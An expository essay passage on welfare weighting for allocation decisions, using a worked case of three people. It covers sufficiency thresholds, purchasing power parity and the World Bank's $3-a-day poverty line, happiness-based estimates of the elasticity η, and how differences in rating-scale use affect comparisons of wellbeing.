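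A simple way to model a shift is to multiply each unit of welfare below the threshold by some number *k* and count each unit above it once. With η = 1 and a threshold of $1,095, only 0.091 of P's gain of 0.336 is below the threshold, and 0.246 is above it. Option A beats C only if *k* is greater than about 3.8, so with *k* = 2 the system funds R's project. If we raise the threshold to $25,000, P's whole gain is below it and A wins with *k* = 2. Under this rule, a designer who sets a low threshold to concentrate on the very poor can end up helping them less.

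Casal calls this kind of view "kinky" prioritarianism because it puts a sharp bend in the prioritarian curve. She thinks the view may be redundant. If money improves people's welfare much less above a certain income, a prioritarian or a utilitarian will take that into account without a threshold. A threshold adds something only if welfare itself matters less once people have enough of it.

The view can have more than one threshold. We could multiply units below $1,095 by four, multiply units between $1,095 and $25,000 by two, and count the rest once. A then scores 0.85, B 0.63 and C 0.59. This protects P from destitution and still gives M some priority over R. Each extra threshold makes any single one less important, but with enough of them the steps become hard to distinguish from a smooth prioritarian curve. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* considers reasons for sufficientarians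 to also accept an upper limit, above which people have too much. If R were already over such a limit and further gains had no value, option C would be worth nothing.

### Enough money or enough welfare

Frankfurt's doctrine is about money, while Crisp sets his threshold in welfare. An income threshold is easier to apply, but it ignores what people have to spend their money on. Someone who lives on $1,500 a year and pays $600 of it for care has $900 left, which is less than P has. Yet an income threshold of $1,095 puts this person above it and P below it. Basili and colleagues deal with such cases by grading people on several things, such as income and health, and allowing more than one combination to count as enough, so good health could make up for a lower income.

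A welfare threshold can take care costs, illness and loneliness into account directly, but it requires us to compare levels of welfare. To count the people below the threshold, we need to know only which side of it each person is on, but to add up their shortfalls we also need a common unit. We also have to decide what counts towards having enough. The previous section described a designer who adds 6 units to everyone's welfare for family, friendship and other things money doesn't buy. On that scale, with *z* at $500, P goes from 0.69 to 6.69. A welfare threshold matched to $25,000 of consumption would be 3.91, so P would have enough while still living on $1,000 a year. The designer could raise the threshold by 6 as well, but only by deciding that these goods do nothing to make up for a lack of money.

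Crisp suggests that eighty years of high-quality life is enough for any being, and plausibly more than enough. P surely falls short of that, and M may too. With a threshold this high, Crisp's principle gives priority to the worse off across most of the world's population, and it differs from prioritarianism mainly about people like R. The same threshold applies to animals too. In one of his cases the threshold is 5, a contented dog is at 3 and 1,000 people in considerable pain are at 6. Absolute priority then seems to require giving the dog better biscuits before relieving the people's pain. Crisp is prepared to entertain this, but mentions the alternative of judging each individual by the lives open to it.

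Crisp also doubts that one measure of welfare is enough. If a person whose life has gone very well is dying in pain, compassion favours buying her pain relief over giving a modest benefit to someone whose life as a whole is much worse. But if she only has a bad headache today, a spare cinema ticket should go to the person who is always badly off rather than to her. Crisp concludes that we need to look both at whole lives and at how people are doing now.

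## How purchasing power parity measures real income, and where it fails

The worked case puts P's consumption at $1,000 a year, but P doesn't spend dollars. Suppose P spends 10,000 crowns (an invented currency) a year, and a bank sells a dollar for 25 crowns. At that exchange rate, P lives on $400 a year. The $1,000 figure means that P's crowns buy roughly what $1,000 would buy in the United States.

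Converting incomes at exchange rates understates what people in poor countries can buy. Trade keeps the price of cooking oil fairly similar across countries, but haircuts aren't traded, and a barber in a poor country charges little. Economists at the World Bank attribute the lower cost of living in poorer countries to services like these. PPP corrects for these price differences, and every comparison between P and R depends on how well it does so.

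### From prices to a parity

The conversion rates come from the International Comparison Program (ICP), a network of national and regional statistical agencies that the World Bank coordinates. Statisticians in each country divide all spending on final goods and services into 155 narrow groups, such as rice or hairdressing, called basic headings. They then choose items they can describe precisely enough to find the same thing in different countries. The 2021 list for all regions included 651 items that households buy, according to the World Bank's *International Comparison Program*. National offices collect the prices and report each item's average price across the country for the year.

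Within a heading, the statisticians compare the price of each item across countries and average the ratios. Few countries have data on how much people spend on a particular kind of rice, so the statisticians weight the items only roughly, if at all, for example by counting an important item three times as much as a minor one. The result is a parity for the heading, in crowns per dollar.

The next step combines the headings, using the share of spending that goes to each. This invented example has only two:

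| | Price in P's country | Price in the US | Crowns per dollar | Share of spending in P's country | Share in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice (1 kg) | 40 crowns | $2 | 20 | 80% | 20% |
| Haircut | 100 crowns | $20 | 5 | 20% | 80% |

A basket of goods in the usual American proportions costs $100 in the United States and 800 crowns in P's country, which gives a parity of 8 crowns per dollar. A basket of the goods that people in P's country buy costs 100 crowns there and $8 in the United States, which gives 12.5. Neither basket is a better standard, so the ICP takes the square root of 8 × 12.5, which is 10 crowns per dollar. P's 10,000 crowns then convert to $1,000. Dividing the parity by the exchange rate gives the price level, π (pi), which is 10/25, or 0.4.

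With many countries, such pairwise results are inconsistent. The direct parity between Kenya and India may differ from the one calculated through Brazil. The ICP therefore averages the direct comparison with the indirect ones through other countries, so the parity between P's country and the United States depends slightly on prices in third countries.

Regional agencies first compare the countries in their own region. The World Bank's ICP office then links the regions using a common list of items that all of them price, leaving the relative positions within each region unchanged. Until the 2021 round, the office linked the Commonwealth of Independent States only through Russia, which took part in two regional comparisons. It now uses the common list, as it does for the other regions.

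The 2021 round covered 176 economies, and the World Bank (2024) published the results on 30 May 2024. The United Nations' *Report of the World bank on the International Comparison Programme* (2024) adds that statisticians estimated figures for 19 non-participating economies. The next round has 2024 as its reference year, and national offices planned to collect prices for it during 2024 and 2025. The World Bank's *Minutes of the International Comparison Program Technical Advisory Group* (2025) give the first quarter of 2027 as the publication date. Meeting that date depends partly on funding. The slides for the World Bank's *ICP Inter-Agency Coordination Group Meeting* (2025) record that the programme's managers warned in October 2025 of "acute resource constraints" that threatened the programme's survival.

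After each round, the Bank updates the parities by comparing each country's inflation with American inflation. The parities measured in the next round usually differ somewhat from these estimates, partly because the basket used to measure inflation within a country isn't the one used to compare countries.

### Three dollars a day

PPP also underlies the World Bank's line for extreme poverty. In 1990 a group of researchers converted the national poverty lines of some very poor countries into dollars at PPP and found that six of the lines came to about $1 a day. The Bank still judges extreme poverty by the standards of the poorest countries, although the details have changed.

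National poverty lines are hard to compare because many countries have separate lines for different regions or household sizes, so the World Bank works backwards from official poverty rates. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) gives the example of Ethiopia, where the official poverty rate in 2015 was 23.5%. In the Bank's data, 23.5% of Ethiopians consumed $2.59 a day or less that year, so the Bank uses $2.59 as Ethiopia's line.

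In June 2025 the World Bank raised the international poverty line from $2.15 a day in 2017 prices to $3.00 in 2021 prices. According to the Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025), its staff took the median national poverty line of 23 countries that had been low-income when they last set one. The median was Burkina Faso's line of $3.04, which they rounded to the nearest ten cents.

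American prices rose by only about 11% between 2017 and 2021, which would have taken the line to $2.38. Most of the remaining increase came from new national poverty lines. Several poor countries, mainly in West Africa, had improved their household surveys and recorded more consumption, especially of things other than food. Their governments raised their poverty lines to match. The World Bank economists therefore describe the higher line as a better measurement of what basic needs cost, and deny that it reflects rising ambitions.

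The World Bank (2025) revised its count of people in extreme poverty in 2022 from 713 million to 838 million. The count fell by 45 million in South Asia, where India's new survey recorded more consumption, but rose by 111 million in sub-Saharan Africa. If the poverty line had only kept up with inflation, about 540 million people would have been below it in 2024, rather than 817 million, according to Our World in Data. The higher line therefore raised the count even though people at the bottom turned out to be better off than earlier data had suggested.

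In September 2026 the World Bank (2026) put the number for 2024 slightly higher, at 824 million, or 10.1% of the world's population, and projected 9.8% for 2026. The World Bank's *Poverty* page gives 811 million for 2026, down from about 2.3 billion in 1990.

Moving the line has long been controversial. In *Price Indexes, Inequality, and the Measurement of World Poverty* (2010), Angus Deaton attributed an earlier increase of nearly half a billion in the global poverty count to the way the Bank had updated the line, not to the new price data. India had become too rich to belong to the group of countries whose lines the Bank averaged, and because India's own line was low, the average rose when India left. India's growth therefore made the world seem to have more poor people. A median is less sensitive to a single extreme value, but it still depends heavily on the few countries near the middle,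 which included several that raised their lines before 2025.

The Bank's own commission, chaired by Anthony Atkinson, recommended keeping the poverty line unchanged until 2030. Moatsos (2025) points out that the Bank has changed it twice since then, and estimates that the latest change added 200 million people to the poverty count. The Bank replies that it applied the same method to better data. That is a fair defence of the method's consistency, but it doesn't show whether people left poverty because of a project or because the line changed.

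The World Bank's *Why an extreme poverty line is still needed* accepts that any poverty line is somewhat arbitrary, but argues that a very low one keeps attention on the people in greatest need. It translates $3 a day into $675 a month for a family of six at 2026 prices.

### Whose basket?

The economist Sanjay Reddy and the philosopher Thomas Pogge made a more basic objection in *How Not to Count the Poor*, which circulated from 2002. They argued that the line doesn't correspond to any definite set of human needs, and that general PPPs are the wrong tool for converting it because they include many things poor people never buy. In the example above, someone in P's country who buys only rice faces a parity of 20 crowns per dollar, not 10. Their 10,000 crowns buy as much rice as $500 would in the United States, so the official $1,000 makes them look twice as well off as they are. Reddy and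 Pogge proposed that each country work out the cost of meeting the same basic requirements, such as adequate nutrition, and count the people who can't afford it.

Martin Ravallion, who had helped create the dollar-a-day line at the World Bank, replied that poor countries already base their national lines largely on the cost of food and other basic needs, so an international line drawn from them isn't detached from needs. Another difficulty with the proposal is that someone would still have to decide which requirements to include and how generous to be.

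Spending weights are also biased toward households that spend more. They come from a country's total spending, so a household that spends a hundred times as much as another has a hundred times as much influence on them. In *Purchasing Power Parity Exchange Rates for the Global Poor* (2011), Deaton and Olivier Dupriez used household surveys from 62 developing countries to calculate parities from the spending of people near the poverty line, and found that the new weights alone made little difference.

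This is reassuring about the poverty count, which mostly compares poor people in different developing countries. If food is relatively expensive in both countries, giving it more weight changes both parities similarly. The comparison between P and R is less reassuring, because their countries differ far more in what people buy. Deaton thought that PPP comparisons between very different countries had weak foundations in both theory and evidence, and the gap between 8 and 12.5 in the example shows the kind of uncertainty he meant.

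### What a parity leaves out

Statisticians have to price the same item everywhere, but they also want items that people buy. Teff is a staple grain in Ethiopia and a speciality in most other countries. Pricing it everywhere would compare an everyday food with a luxury, and leaving it out would ignore much of what Ethiopians eat. Quality causes a similar problem. If the rice in P's market contains more broken grains and stones than the rice in R's supermarket, and the price collectors treat the two as the same product, P's food looks cheaper than it is. Quality is even harder to standardise for services.

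A national average price may also be far from the price P pays. A remote village may have cheap vegetables and very expensive medicine, and a single parity for the whole country shows neither. Some governments sell subsidised grain only to households that qualify, so two neighbours can pay different prices for the same sack. The World Bank's advisers include parities for regions within countries in their longer-term research agenda, and they still list housing, health and education among the services that are hard to compare.

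State schools and clinics seldom have a market price, so in many regions statisticians compare what governments pay their staff and then adjust for differences in productivity. Errors in that step distort comparisons of whole economies, but they have less effect on P's $1,000, because household consumption doesn't include what the state provides free. That omission matters more for P than the pricing errors do. Suppose two people each consume $1,000 a year, but one has a free clinic nearby and the other spends $100 of the $1,000 on treatment. The first is better off, although their measured consumption is the same.

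Measured consumption also leaves out most work at home. A careful survey values the maize that P grows and eats, but not the hours P spends fetching water, cooking or looking after children. If P takes a paid job and starts buying cooked food, measured consumption rises by the whole price of the meals, even though P was already eating.

The total also depends on how interviewers ask about spending. In India they used to ask about the previous 30 days for all purchases. They now ask about the previous 7 days for perishable food and the previous 365 for certain infrequent purchases, and people report more consumption. Because the international line went up partly in response to better surveys, it may exaggerate poverty in countries that still use older questionnaires. Surveys in rich countries also mostly measure income after tax, whereas those in poor countries mostly measure consumption.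 The World Bank estimates that a family of six that consumes $675 a month typically has an income of about $810, or 20% more.

For the 19 economies that didn't take part in the 2021 round, statisticians used a regression to predict parities from other official data. Household surveys can also be several years old. The World Bank updates them using the growth rate of the whole economy, which assumes that everyone's consumption has grown at the same rate. If growth went mainly to people in cities, this adjustment overstates how well someone like P is doing. The Bank describes PPPs as approximations, subject to errors of sampling, measurement and classification.

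### When an error matters

How much an error in PPP affects a welfare weight depends on what the recipient gets. Let *m* be P's yearly spending in dollars at the market exchange rate ($400) and π the price level (0.4). P's real consumption is *m*/π, or $1,000. If a donor exchanges one dollar for crowns and gives them to P, P can buy 1/π dollars' worth of goods at PPP. On the curve with elasticity η, each of these adds (*m*/π)^(−η) to P's welfare, so the whole gain is

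(1/π) × (*m*/π)^(−η) = *m*^(−η) × π^(η−1)

When η is 1, π disappears and the gain is 1/*m*. Suppose statisticians discover that prices in P's country are 20% higher than they thought. The dollar then buys a sixth less than the donor believed, but P is also poorer, and at η = 1 the two corrections cancel. If R lives in the United States, a market dollar does 250 times as much for P as for R ($100,000 divided by $400), regardless of the ICP's price estimates. GiveWell could therefore compare cash gifts to people in different countries without PPP data, because its model gave each doubling of consumption equal value.

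The cancellation fails at other values of η. It also fails if the analyst measures the gain in correct PPP dollars, for example because P will receive a known quantity of food, but uses the wrong parity for P's existing consumption. The weight on each PPP dollar is then (*m*/π)^(−η), and none of the parity error cancels. The table shows how much the 20% correction changes P's weight.

| η | One market dollar to P | One PPP dollar to P |
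|---|---|---|
| 0 | −17% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | +20% |
| 1.5 | +10% | +31% |
| 2 | +20% | +44% |

Even the larger changes are small compared with the gap between P and R. At η = 1.5, a PPP dollar to P counts 1,000 times as much as one to R before the correction and about 1,310 times as much after it. In the worked case, if the analyst converted both P's consumption and the gain from option A with the same wrong parity, A still raises P's consumption by 40%. Correcting the parity moves the value of η at which A overtakes C only from 1.118 to 1.114.

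If A instead delivers goods that are really worth $400 at PPP, P's true initial consumption matters more. At η = 1, A overtakes B if P consumes less than $800 and overtakes C if P consumes less than $500. For A to overtake C, prices would have to be twice as high as the ICP estimates. An error that large would be remarkable for a whole country, but it is exactly what a person who buys only rice faces.

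Comparisons between two poor people are much more sensitive to errors in parity. Suppose a system has to choose between P and someone in another country who lives on $1,150 a year. A 20% error in either country's parity can reverse which of them appears poorer. The World Bank warns users not to read much into small differences between countries, but a system that ranks villages by consumption per head acts on such differences unless its designers build in a margin of error.

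Prioritarian weights can be more sensitive too, because they also depend on P's level of welfare. With the logarithmic formula and zero welfare at $500 a year, the 20% correction lowers P's welfare from 0.69 to 0.51. This raises the priority weight on each unit of P's welfare by 36%, even for a market dollar at η = 1.

Under a sufficientarian rule, a small error can reverse the decision. If the ICP has overstated prices in P's country by 10%, P really consumes $1,100 a year and is above the line of $1,095. The Bank's revision of the line also moved P across it. In 2021 prices, the old line was about $870 a year, so P was above it and is below the new one. A system that put everyone below the Bank's line first, and otherwise maximised total welfare at η = 1, would have funded R's project before the June 2025 revision and P's after it, although neither person's life had changed.

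## How much an extra dollar adds to wellbeing at different incomes

Whether a utilitarian funds P's project or R's depends on η, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. One way to estimate η is to ask people with different incomes how their lives are going. A life satisfaction question asks people to judge their lives as a whole, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The polling company Gallup uses a similar question called the Cantril ladder, on which 10 is the best possible life for the respondent and 0 the worst. Other researchers study how people feel from moment to moment. They either ask about yesterday's feelings or avoid errors of memory by prompting people on their phones at random times to report how they feel. A hedonist would care more about these feelings, while someone who thinks people's lives go well when they get what they want might trust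 the ladder more.

### Three American studies

*High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010) analysed more than 450,000 answers that Gallup collected from US residents in 2008 and 2009. People placed their lives on the ladder and said whether they had felt emotions such as enjoyment, worry or sadness the day before. Ladder scores rose steadily with the logarithm of household income. The average score was 0.23 points higher for people with $90,000 to $120,000 a year than for people with $60,000 to $90,000, and another 0.23 points higher for people with more than $120,000. Feelings also improved with income, but only up to about $75,000.

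Low income also made other misfortunes worse. Among people with incomes of at least $3,000 a month, 19% of those without headaches reported worry and sadness, compared with 38% of those with headaches. Among people with incomes below $1,000 a month, the figures were 38% and 70%.

Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no plateau in feelings. The study collected 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults, who answered the question "How do you feel right now?" on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". The slope of feelings against log income was 0.109 up to $80,000 and 0.110 above it. Killingsworth suspected that the yes-or-no questions in earlier work had hidden the continuing rise. In that work, well over 80% of answers from better-off people were already at the top of the scale for positive feelings,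 leaving little room to record any improvement. However, Killingsworth's participants were not a representative sample of Americans, while Gallup's survey was designed to have one.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the phone data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) compared the least happy people in each income band with the least happy in other bands, the middle with the middle, and so on. Among the least happy 15 to 20%, feelings improved with income up to $100,000 and then hardly at all. Above $100,000, feelings kept improving at about the same rate for people in the middle, and improved faster for the happiest. The paper suggests that some miseries, such as bereavement and clinical depression, remain however much money a person has. If R's unhappiness is of that kind, option C may do very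 little for R.

A straight line against log income corresponds to an η of 1, so a dollar matters less the more one has. The absence of a plateau therefore doesn't mean, as people sometimes assume, that the rich need more money as much as anyone. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why income inequality in America is hurting collective happiness*, a given sum in pay rises should bring 100 times as much happiness to people on $40,000 as to people on $4 million.

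The differences in feeling are also small. Median happiness at $250,000 was about five points higher than at $15,000 on a 100-point scale. At that rate, R's 80% rise would correspond to an improvement of about one point. Some studies find no relationship. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* cites analyses of an American time-use survey and a German household panel in which income did not predict daily happiness.

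We can't learn much about P from any of this. P lives on about $83 a month, and Kahneman and Deaton discarded reports of household income below $500 a month because they couldn't treat them as serious estimates.

### Rich countries and poor ones

For people like P we need worldwide data. *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026) uses ladder scores that Gallup collected from more than 1.5 million people in 158 countries between 2009 and 2019. Among people in the same country and year, a doubling of household income was associated with a score about 0.3 points higher. This figure was reasonably similar in poor, middle-income and rich countries.

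We would expect this similarity if η were 1. Suppose people in one group of countries are 20 times richer than people in another. With η at 1.5, doubling income should add 4.5 times as much wellbeing in the poorer group, and with η at 2 it should add 20 times as much. Differences that large would be hard to miss if people in different countries use the scale in the same way.

The raw worldwide data are even weak evidence for a value below 1. A logarithmic curve fits well up to about $11,500 a year, but most people above that level report higher scores than the curve predicts. However, richer respondents mostly live in countries with better hospitals and less corruption, so fitting one curve to everyone in the world counts the effects of those conditions as effects of personal income.

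Some poor societies report far more satisfaction than their incomes suggest. DailyGood describes an analysis of 116 countries in which Nicaragua, Nepal and Kyrgyzstan did much better than their wealth predicted. In 2024, Eric Galbraith and colleagues published a survey of 2,966 people in 19 small Indigenous and local communities, most of which had cash incomes below $1,000 a person. Average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, about the same as the average ladder score in high-income countries. Cash income leaves out food that people grow or gather, so many of those surveyed may consume more than P does. Even so, P's life may be going better than $1,000 a year suggests.

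That would matter more to a prioritarian than to a utilitarian, because people can be satisfied with their lives and still gain a lot from extra money. The cases show that income is only one influence on satisfaction, but they don't show how much another $400 would add.

### Easterlin's paradox

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, yet Americans in general had not become happier as the country grew richer. He argued that people judge their incomes against other people's, so nobody moves ahead if everyone's income doubles.

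Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the paradox in 2008. They found that people in richer countries were more satisfied and that growth tended to raise satisfaction, and they found no income at which the relationship stopped. Oparina and colleagues' results partly support both sides. Average ladder scores rose with national income in low-income countries, but in high-income countries income growth had no significant correlation with growth in happiness. Their eleven-year period is short for testing this, though Economics Observatory's *Does getting richer make people happier?* says the result agrees with longer records from the United States, Germany and Australia.

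Comparisons between rich countries depend on what else an analyst holds constant. The annual *World Happiness Report* relates national happiness scores to income, social support, healthy life expectancy, freedom, generosity and corruption. When Oparina and colleagues control for the last five, the richer countries in the high-income group are no longer significantly happier than the others. But if national income pays for healthcare that extends people's lives, controlling for life expectancy removes part of income's effect. The Gallup data can't show whether this happens.

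*Economic development and emotional well-being* gives less support to Easterlin's view. It covers 33 European countries and finds that people's everyday feelings improve as their country's economy grows, at least when surveys let them grade their feelings instead of answering yes or no.

If Easterlin's explanation is right, some of R's gain under option C is offset by losses to people who compare themselves with R. Surveys that compare individuals would then overstate how much C adds to total wellbeing. The same could be true of P's gain, although better food and medicine presumably help P whatever the neighbours have.

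### What happens when people receive money

People with higher incomes might be happier for reasons other than income. Good health raises both income and satisfaction, and cheerful people may find it easier to get promoted. Following the same people over time removes the influence of any traits that stay fixed. When Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007) did this with German and British panel data in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, the slope of satisfaction against log income fell by about a third. Some of that fall probably comes from errors in recorded income, which flatten the slope more when the estimate uses only changes in income.

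An overstated slope doesn't necessarily bias η. If the surveys exaggerate the effect of money by half at every income, the ratio between P's gain and R's is unchanged. The exaggeration becomes a problem if it differs between rich and poor, or if an AI system has to weigh money against something else, such as treatment for depression.

Experiments give better evidence of cause. In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly gave unconditional payments to about 500 households, and researchers compared their answers with those of households that got nothing. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Psychology* reports that the payments raised happiness. Some households received a lump sum of $404, almost exactly what P would gain from option A. *Paying for Happiness* (Kilburn, Handa and colleagues, 2018) covers 3,365 very poor households in Malawi. Half of their village clusters were chosen at random for a government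 cash programme. After a year of payments, caregivers in the programme were more satisfied with their lives and more likely to expect a better future.

McGuire and Kaiser's *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Cash Transfers* combined 45 studies with 116,999 participants in low- and middle-income countries. After an average of two years, transfers had raised wellbeing by 0.13 standard deviations and mental health by 0.07. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. If answers in these studies vary as much as ladder scores do in low-income countries, a rise of 0.13 standard deviations is about 0.3 points out of 10.

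Larger transfers have larger effects. According to Orkin and Ridley in *Psychology and Cash Transfers*, doubling a household's income would raise wellbeing or mental health by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first year, and the gain would shrink by about 0.02 each year. On the same conversion, the first-year gain is about 0.45 ladder points, more than the 0.3 that Oparina and colleagues found by comparing people with different incomes. So the correlation between income and wellbeing among poor people doesn't seem to overstate how much money helps them.

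Orkin and Ridley find little sign that recipients exaggerate their happiness out of gratitude or to protect future payments. In one trial, telling people which answers the researchers expected didn't change how much depression they reported. But two trials found no significant change in cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, even though participants said they felt better.

The evidence on how cash transfers affect neighbours is mixed. In an early analysis of the Kenyan payments, Johannes Haushofer and colleagues found that people became less satisfied with their lives when others in their village received money, although the effect faded. A later and much larger Kenyan trial by Dennis Egger and colleagues found that households outside the programme also consumed more, because recipients spent their money locally. McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen called for more research on these effects,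 and on what happens after five years, in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of cash transfers* (2021). Effects on neighbours could make the total gain from option A smaller or larger than P's own.

### The same gift to richer and poorer people

Estimating η requires comparable evidence about better-off people. Several American programmes have produced no detectable gain. *Annual Research Review* reports that one-off payments during the pandemic did not reduce symptoms of depression and anxiety, and that mothers who received larger monthly payments were no less distressed after a year than those who received smaller ones. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because at the slope that Oparina and colleagues estimate, a 20% rise in household income would add less than 0.1 points to ladder scores, which a trial could easily miss.

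Dwyer and Dunn (2022), in *Wealth redistribution promotes happiness*, tested a much larger sum. Anonymous donors gave $10,000 to each of 200 people in seven countries, and the researchers compared them with a control group. Basic Income Today's *Small study suggests money can buy happiness* reports that recipients in Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya gained three times as much happiness as those in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. Within the same country, people on $10,000 a year gained twice as much as people on $100,000, according to Susan Pinker's *How Happy Can a Windfall Make You?*

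The twofold difference is smaller than most economists would predict. If η were 1 and recipients spent the money within a year, those on $10,000 should have gained 7.3 times as much as those on $100,000. A ratio of two corresponds to an η of about 0.35, or slightly less if they spread the spending over several years. With an η of 0.35, R's project is far ahead in the utilitarian ranking.

That number isn't reliable. With only 200 recipients, the ratio is imprecise, and the study didn't detect any gain among households with more than about $123,000 a year, which points towards a higher η. Receiving a surprise gift may also please people whatever their income. Orkin and Ridley mention a similar possibility for cash programmes, where some of the benefit seems not to depend on the amount. If everyone in Dwyer and Dunn's experiment got the same boost from being chosen, the gains of rich and poor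 would look more alike than their gains from the money alone. According to *Inequality, well-being, and the problem of the unknown reporting function*, a strength of the experiment is that it establishes cause, but its conclusion about inequality depends on how people turn feelings into numbers.

### Estimates of η

Layard and colleagues estimated η directly from six surveys that together covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. They included only people aged 30 to 55, whose current income is a fair guide to what they usually earn. They tried values of η from 0 to 3 to find which best predicted reported wellbeing, after allowing for age, sex, education, marriage and work. The best values for the six surveys lay between 1.19 and 1.34, and the combined estimate was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.37). The British Treasury based its value of 1.3 on this work.

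A utilitarian would fund P's project at any value in that interval. But Layard and colleagues compared people only within the same country and year, and dropped the 5% at each extreme whose incomes were furthest from what their circumstances predicted. To apply 1.26 to P and R, we have to assume the same curve holds across a hundredfold difference in consumption. If it did, doubling P's consumption would add 3.3 times as much to wellbeing as doubling R's. That fits poorly with the similar slopes that Oparina and colleagues found in rich and poor countries.

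Economists have also tried to infer η from behaviour and public policy. Each method needs an assumption that could fail.

| Evidence | What the analyst assumes | What else the estimate may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles and insurance | People avoid risk only because extra money is worth less to them when they have more | Dislike of risk itself, or poor forecasts of how they would feel |
| Saving and borrowing | People spread their spending to get the most welfare over time | Habits, limits on borrowing, or a taste for steady spending |
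| Demand for food | The benefit of food doesn't depend on what else people buy | Links between food and other goods |
| Income tax schedules | Governments ask for an equal sacrifice of welfare from everyone | Political bargaining, work incentives, or priority for the badly off |
| Payments for safety | The same small cut in the risk of death is equally good for everyone | Differences in how long and how good people's lives would be |

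Estimates of η from risky choices vary the most. Layard and colleagues cite work on game shows in which contestants were almost indifferent to risk, which suggests an η near 0, and a study of insurance that implies an η above 10. Real differences in how quickly money loses its value are unlikely to explain such a wide range. Hammitt considers the whole approach logically flawed because choices under risk don't show how much welfare each outcome brings, an objection Sen and Weymark also made to Harsanyi. Philosophers such as Broome reply that we should measure welfare on a scale where people are neutral about risks to it. This makes the inference valid by adding an assumption about welfare, but an analyst still has to choose from estimates that range from near 0 to above 10.

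If legislators tax the rich more heavily because they give priority to the badly off, an η estimated from tax schedules already includes that priority, just as welfare weights taken from public opinion do.

Payments for safety show how much the assumption matters. Suppose a person's willingness to pay for a small cut in the risk of death rises by 0.6% for each 1% rise in income. R would then pay about 16 times as much as P. If the cut benefits both equally, a dollar is worth 16 times as much to P as to R, which implies an η of 0.6. But if R's life contains more welfare than P's, R has more to lose by dying. That would explain some of the extra payment, so the true η would be below 0.6.

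A meta-analysis of 158 studies from the United States and Britain found an average η of 1.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.18 to 2.05. Most of the studies infer η from how people spread their spending over time. The interval describes only the uncertainty about the average, and individual estimates vary much more widely. Among the estimates based on spending over time, 14% are negative, which would mean that money becomes more valuable as people get richer, and 26% are above 5. Averaging can cancel out random errors, but if people also smooth their spending out of habit, more studies of the same kind would have the same bias.

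### Which values the evidence excludes

We can rule out an η of 0, at which a dollar would be worth as much to R as to P. Every large survey of life satisfaction contradicts it, and so does Dwyer and Dunn's experiment.

We can rule out η values of 2 and above only if we trust happiness scores. In the six surveys that Layard and colleagues used, every confidence interval for η lies below 1.7, and if η were 2, doubling income would matter far more in poor countries than it appears to. Someone who rejects happiness scores as a measure of welfare can't use this evidence, and estimates from behaviour vary too widely to rule out those values.

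Happiness scores support values of η from about 1 to 1.4, although Dwyer and Dunn's experiment doesn't rule out lower ones. The ranking of the three projects changes completely between 1.06 and 1.22, and no available study estimates η precisely enough to settle that ranking. A single η also probably doesn't describe everyone from $1,000 to $100,000 a year. A system that reported A or C as the clear utilitarian choice would therefore overstate the evidence.

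The evidence is much clearer when the sums are equal. Even at an η of 0.35, an extra dollar would add five times as much welfare for P as for R. So a designer can be confident that $400 would do more good for P than for R, even without knowing whether $400 for P would do more good than $80,000 for R.

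## Whether two people's happiness scores mean the same

Happiness scores support an η of about 1 to 1.4 only if a point on the scale means the same to poor people as to rich people. Scale use, or how a person turns feelings into a number, could differ in two ways. Some people give higher numbers for the same feelings (a shift), and some spread their answers over more of the scale (a stretch). Even if everyone used the scale alike, its steps could be unequal, so that moving from 3 to 4 was a bigger improvement than moving from 7 to 8.

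Suppose P's answer rises from 5 to 5.5 after option A and R's rises from 7 to 7.8 after option C. P may still have gained more than R if they use the scale differently. For example, R might use it as the average person does, while P reports only half of any difference from 6. On the average person's scale, P then went from 4 to 5, a gain of 1 point compared with R's 0.8. A constant shift wouldn't affect the comparison of gains. If P's answers were instead all one point too high, P would really have gone from 4 to 4.5, which is still a gain of half a point. A utilitarian can therefore ignore constant shifts, but prioritarians and sufficientarians can't.

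### Calibration questions

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measured shifts and stretches in people's use of rating scales by asking them to rate things that are the same for everyone. Their main sample was 3,358 US residents recruited online. On a slider from 0 to 100, people rated the darkness of a circle, the curviness of a line and the size of a region on an imaginary continent. They also rated short descriptions of situations, such as having a good or bad memory. Someone who gives the same circles higher numbers than other people do may also give their own life higher numbers out of habit.

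The model behind the correction is

reported score − 60 = shift + stretch × (common score − 60) + errors

The common score is what respondents would report on average if they were all in a given person's situation, and people's use of the scale varied around a point near 60. Comparing a person's 18 calibration answers with the average answers gives an estimate of that person's shift and stretch. Shifts had a standard deviation of 7.9 points, and about 95% of stretches were between 0.4 and 1.6. When the average person reports a change of 10 points, someone with a stretch of 0.4 would report a change of 4 points, and someone with a stretch of 1.6 would report 16.

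Using calibration questions to adjust for differences in how people use a happiness scale requires four assumptions. The first is that a straight line can convert one person's scale use into another's, which fits the data fairly well. The second is that everyone perceives a calibration question the same way. The third is that people use the scale the same way for calibration questions as for their own wellbeing. The fourth is that random errors in their answers are unrelated to their wellbeing or scale use. The second and third are hard to satisfy together. People probably see the same grey circle, but they may not rate circles the way they rate their lives. Descriptions of lives are more like what people rate when they report their own wellbeing, but respondents may fill in missing details from their own circumstances.

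One check suggests the correction works. Benjamin and colleagues asked people to rate their height from 0 to 100 and to give it in feet and inches. The standardised slope between the two was 0.49 before the correction and 0.85 after, where 1 would be a perfect match. For weight, it rose from 0.40 to 0.91.

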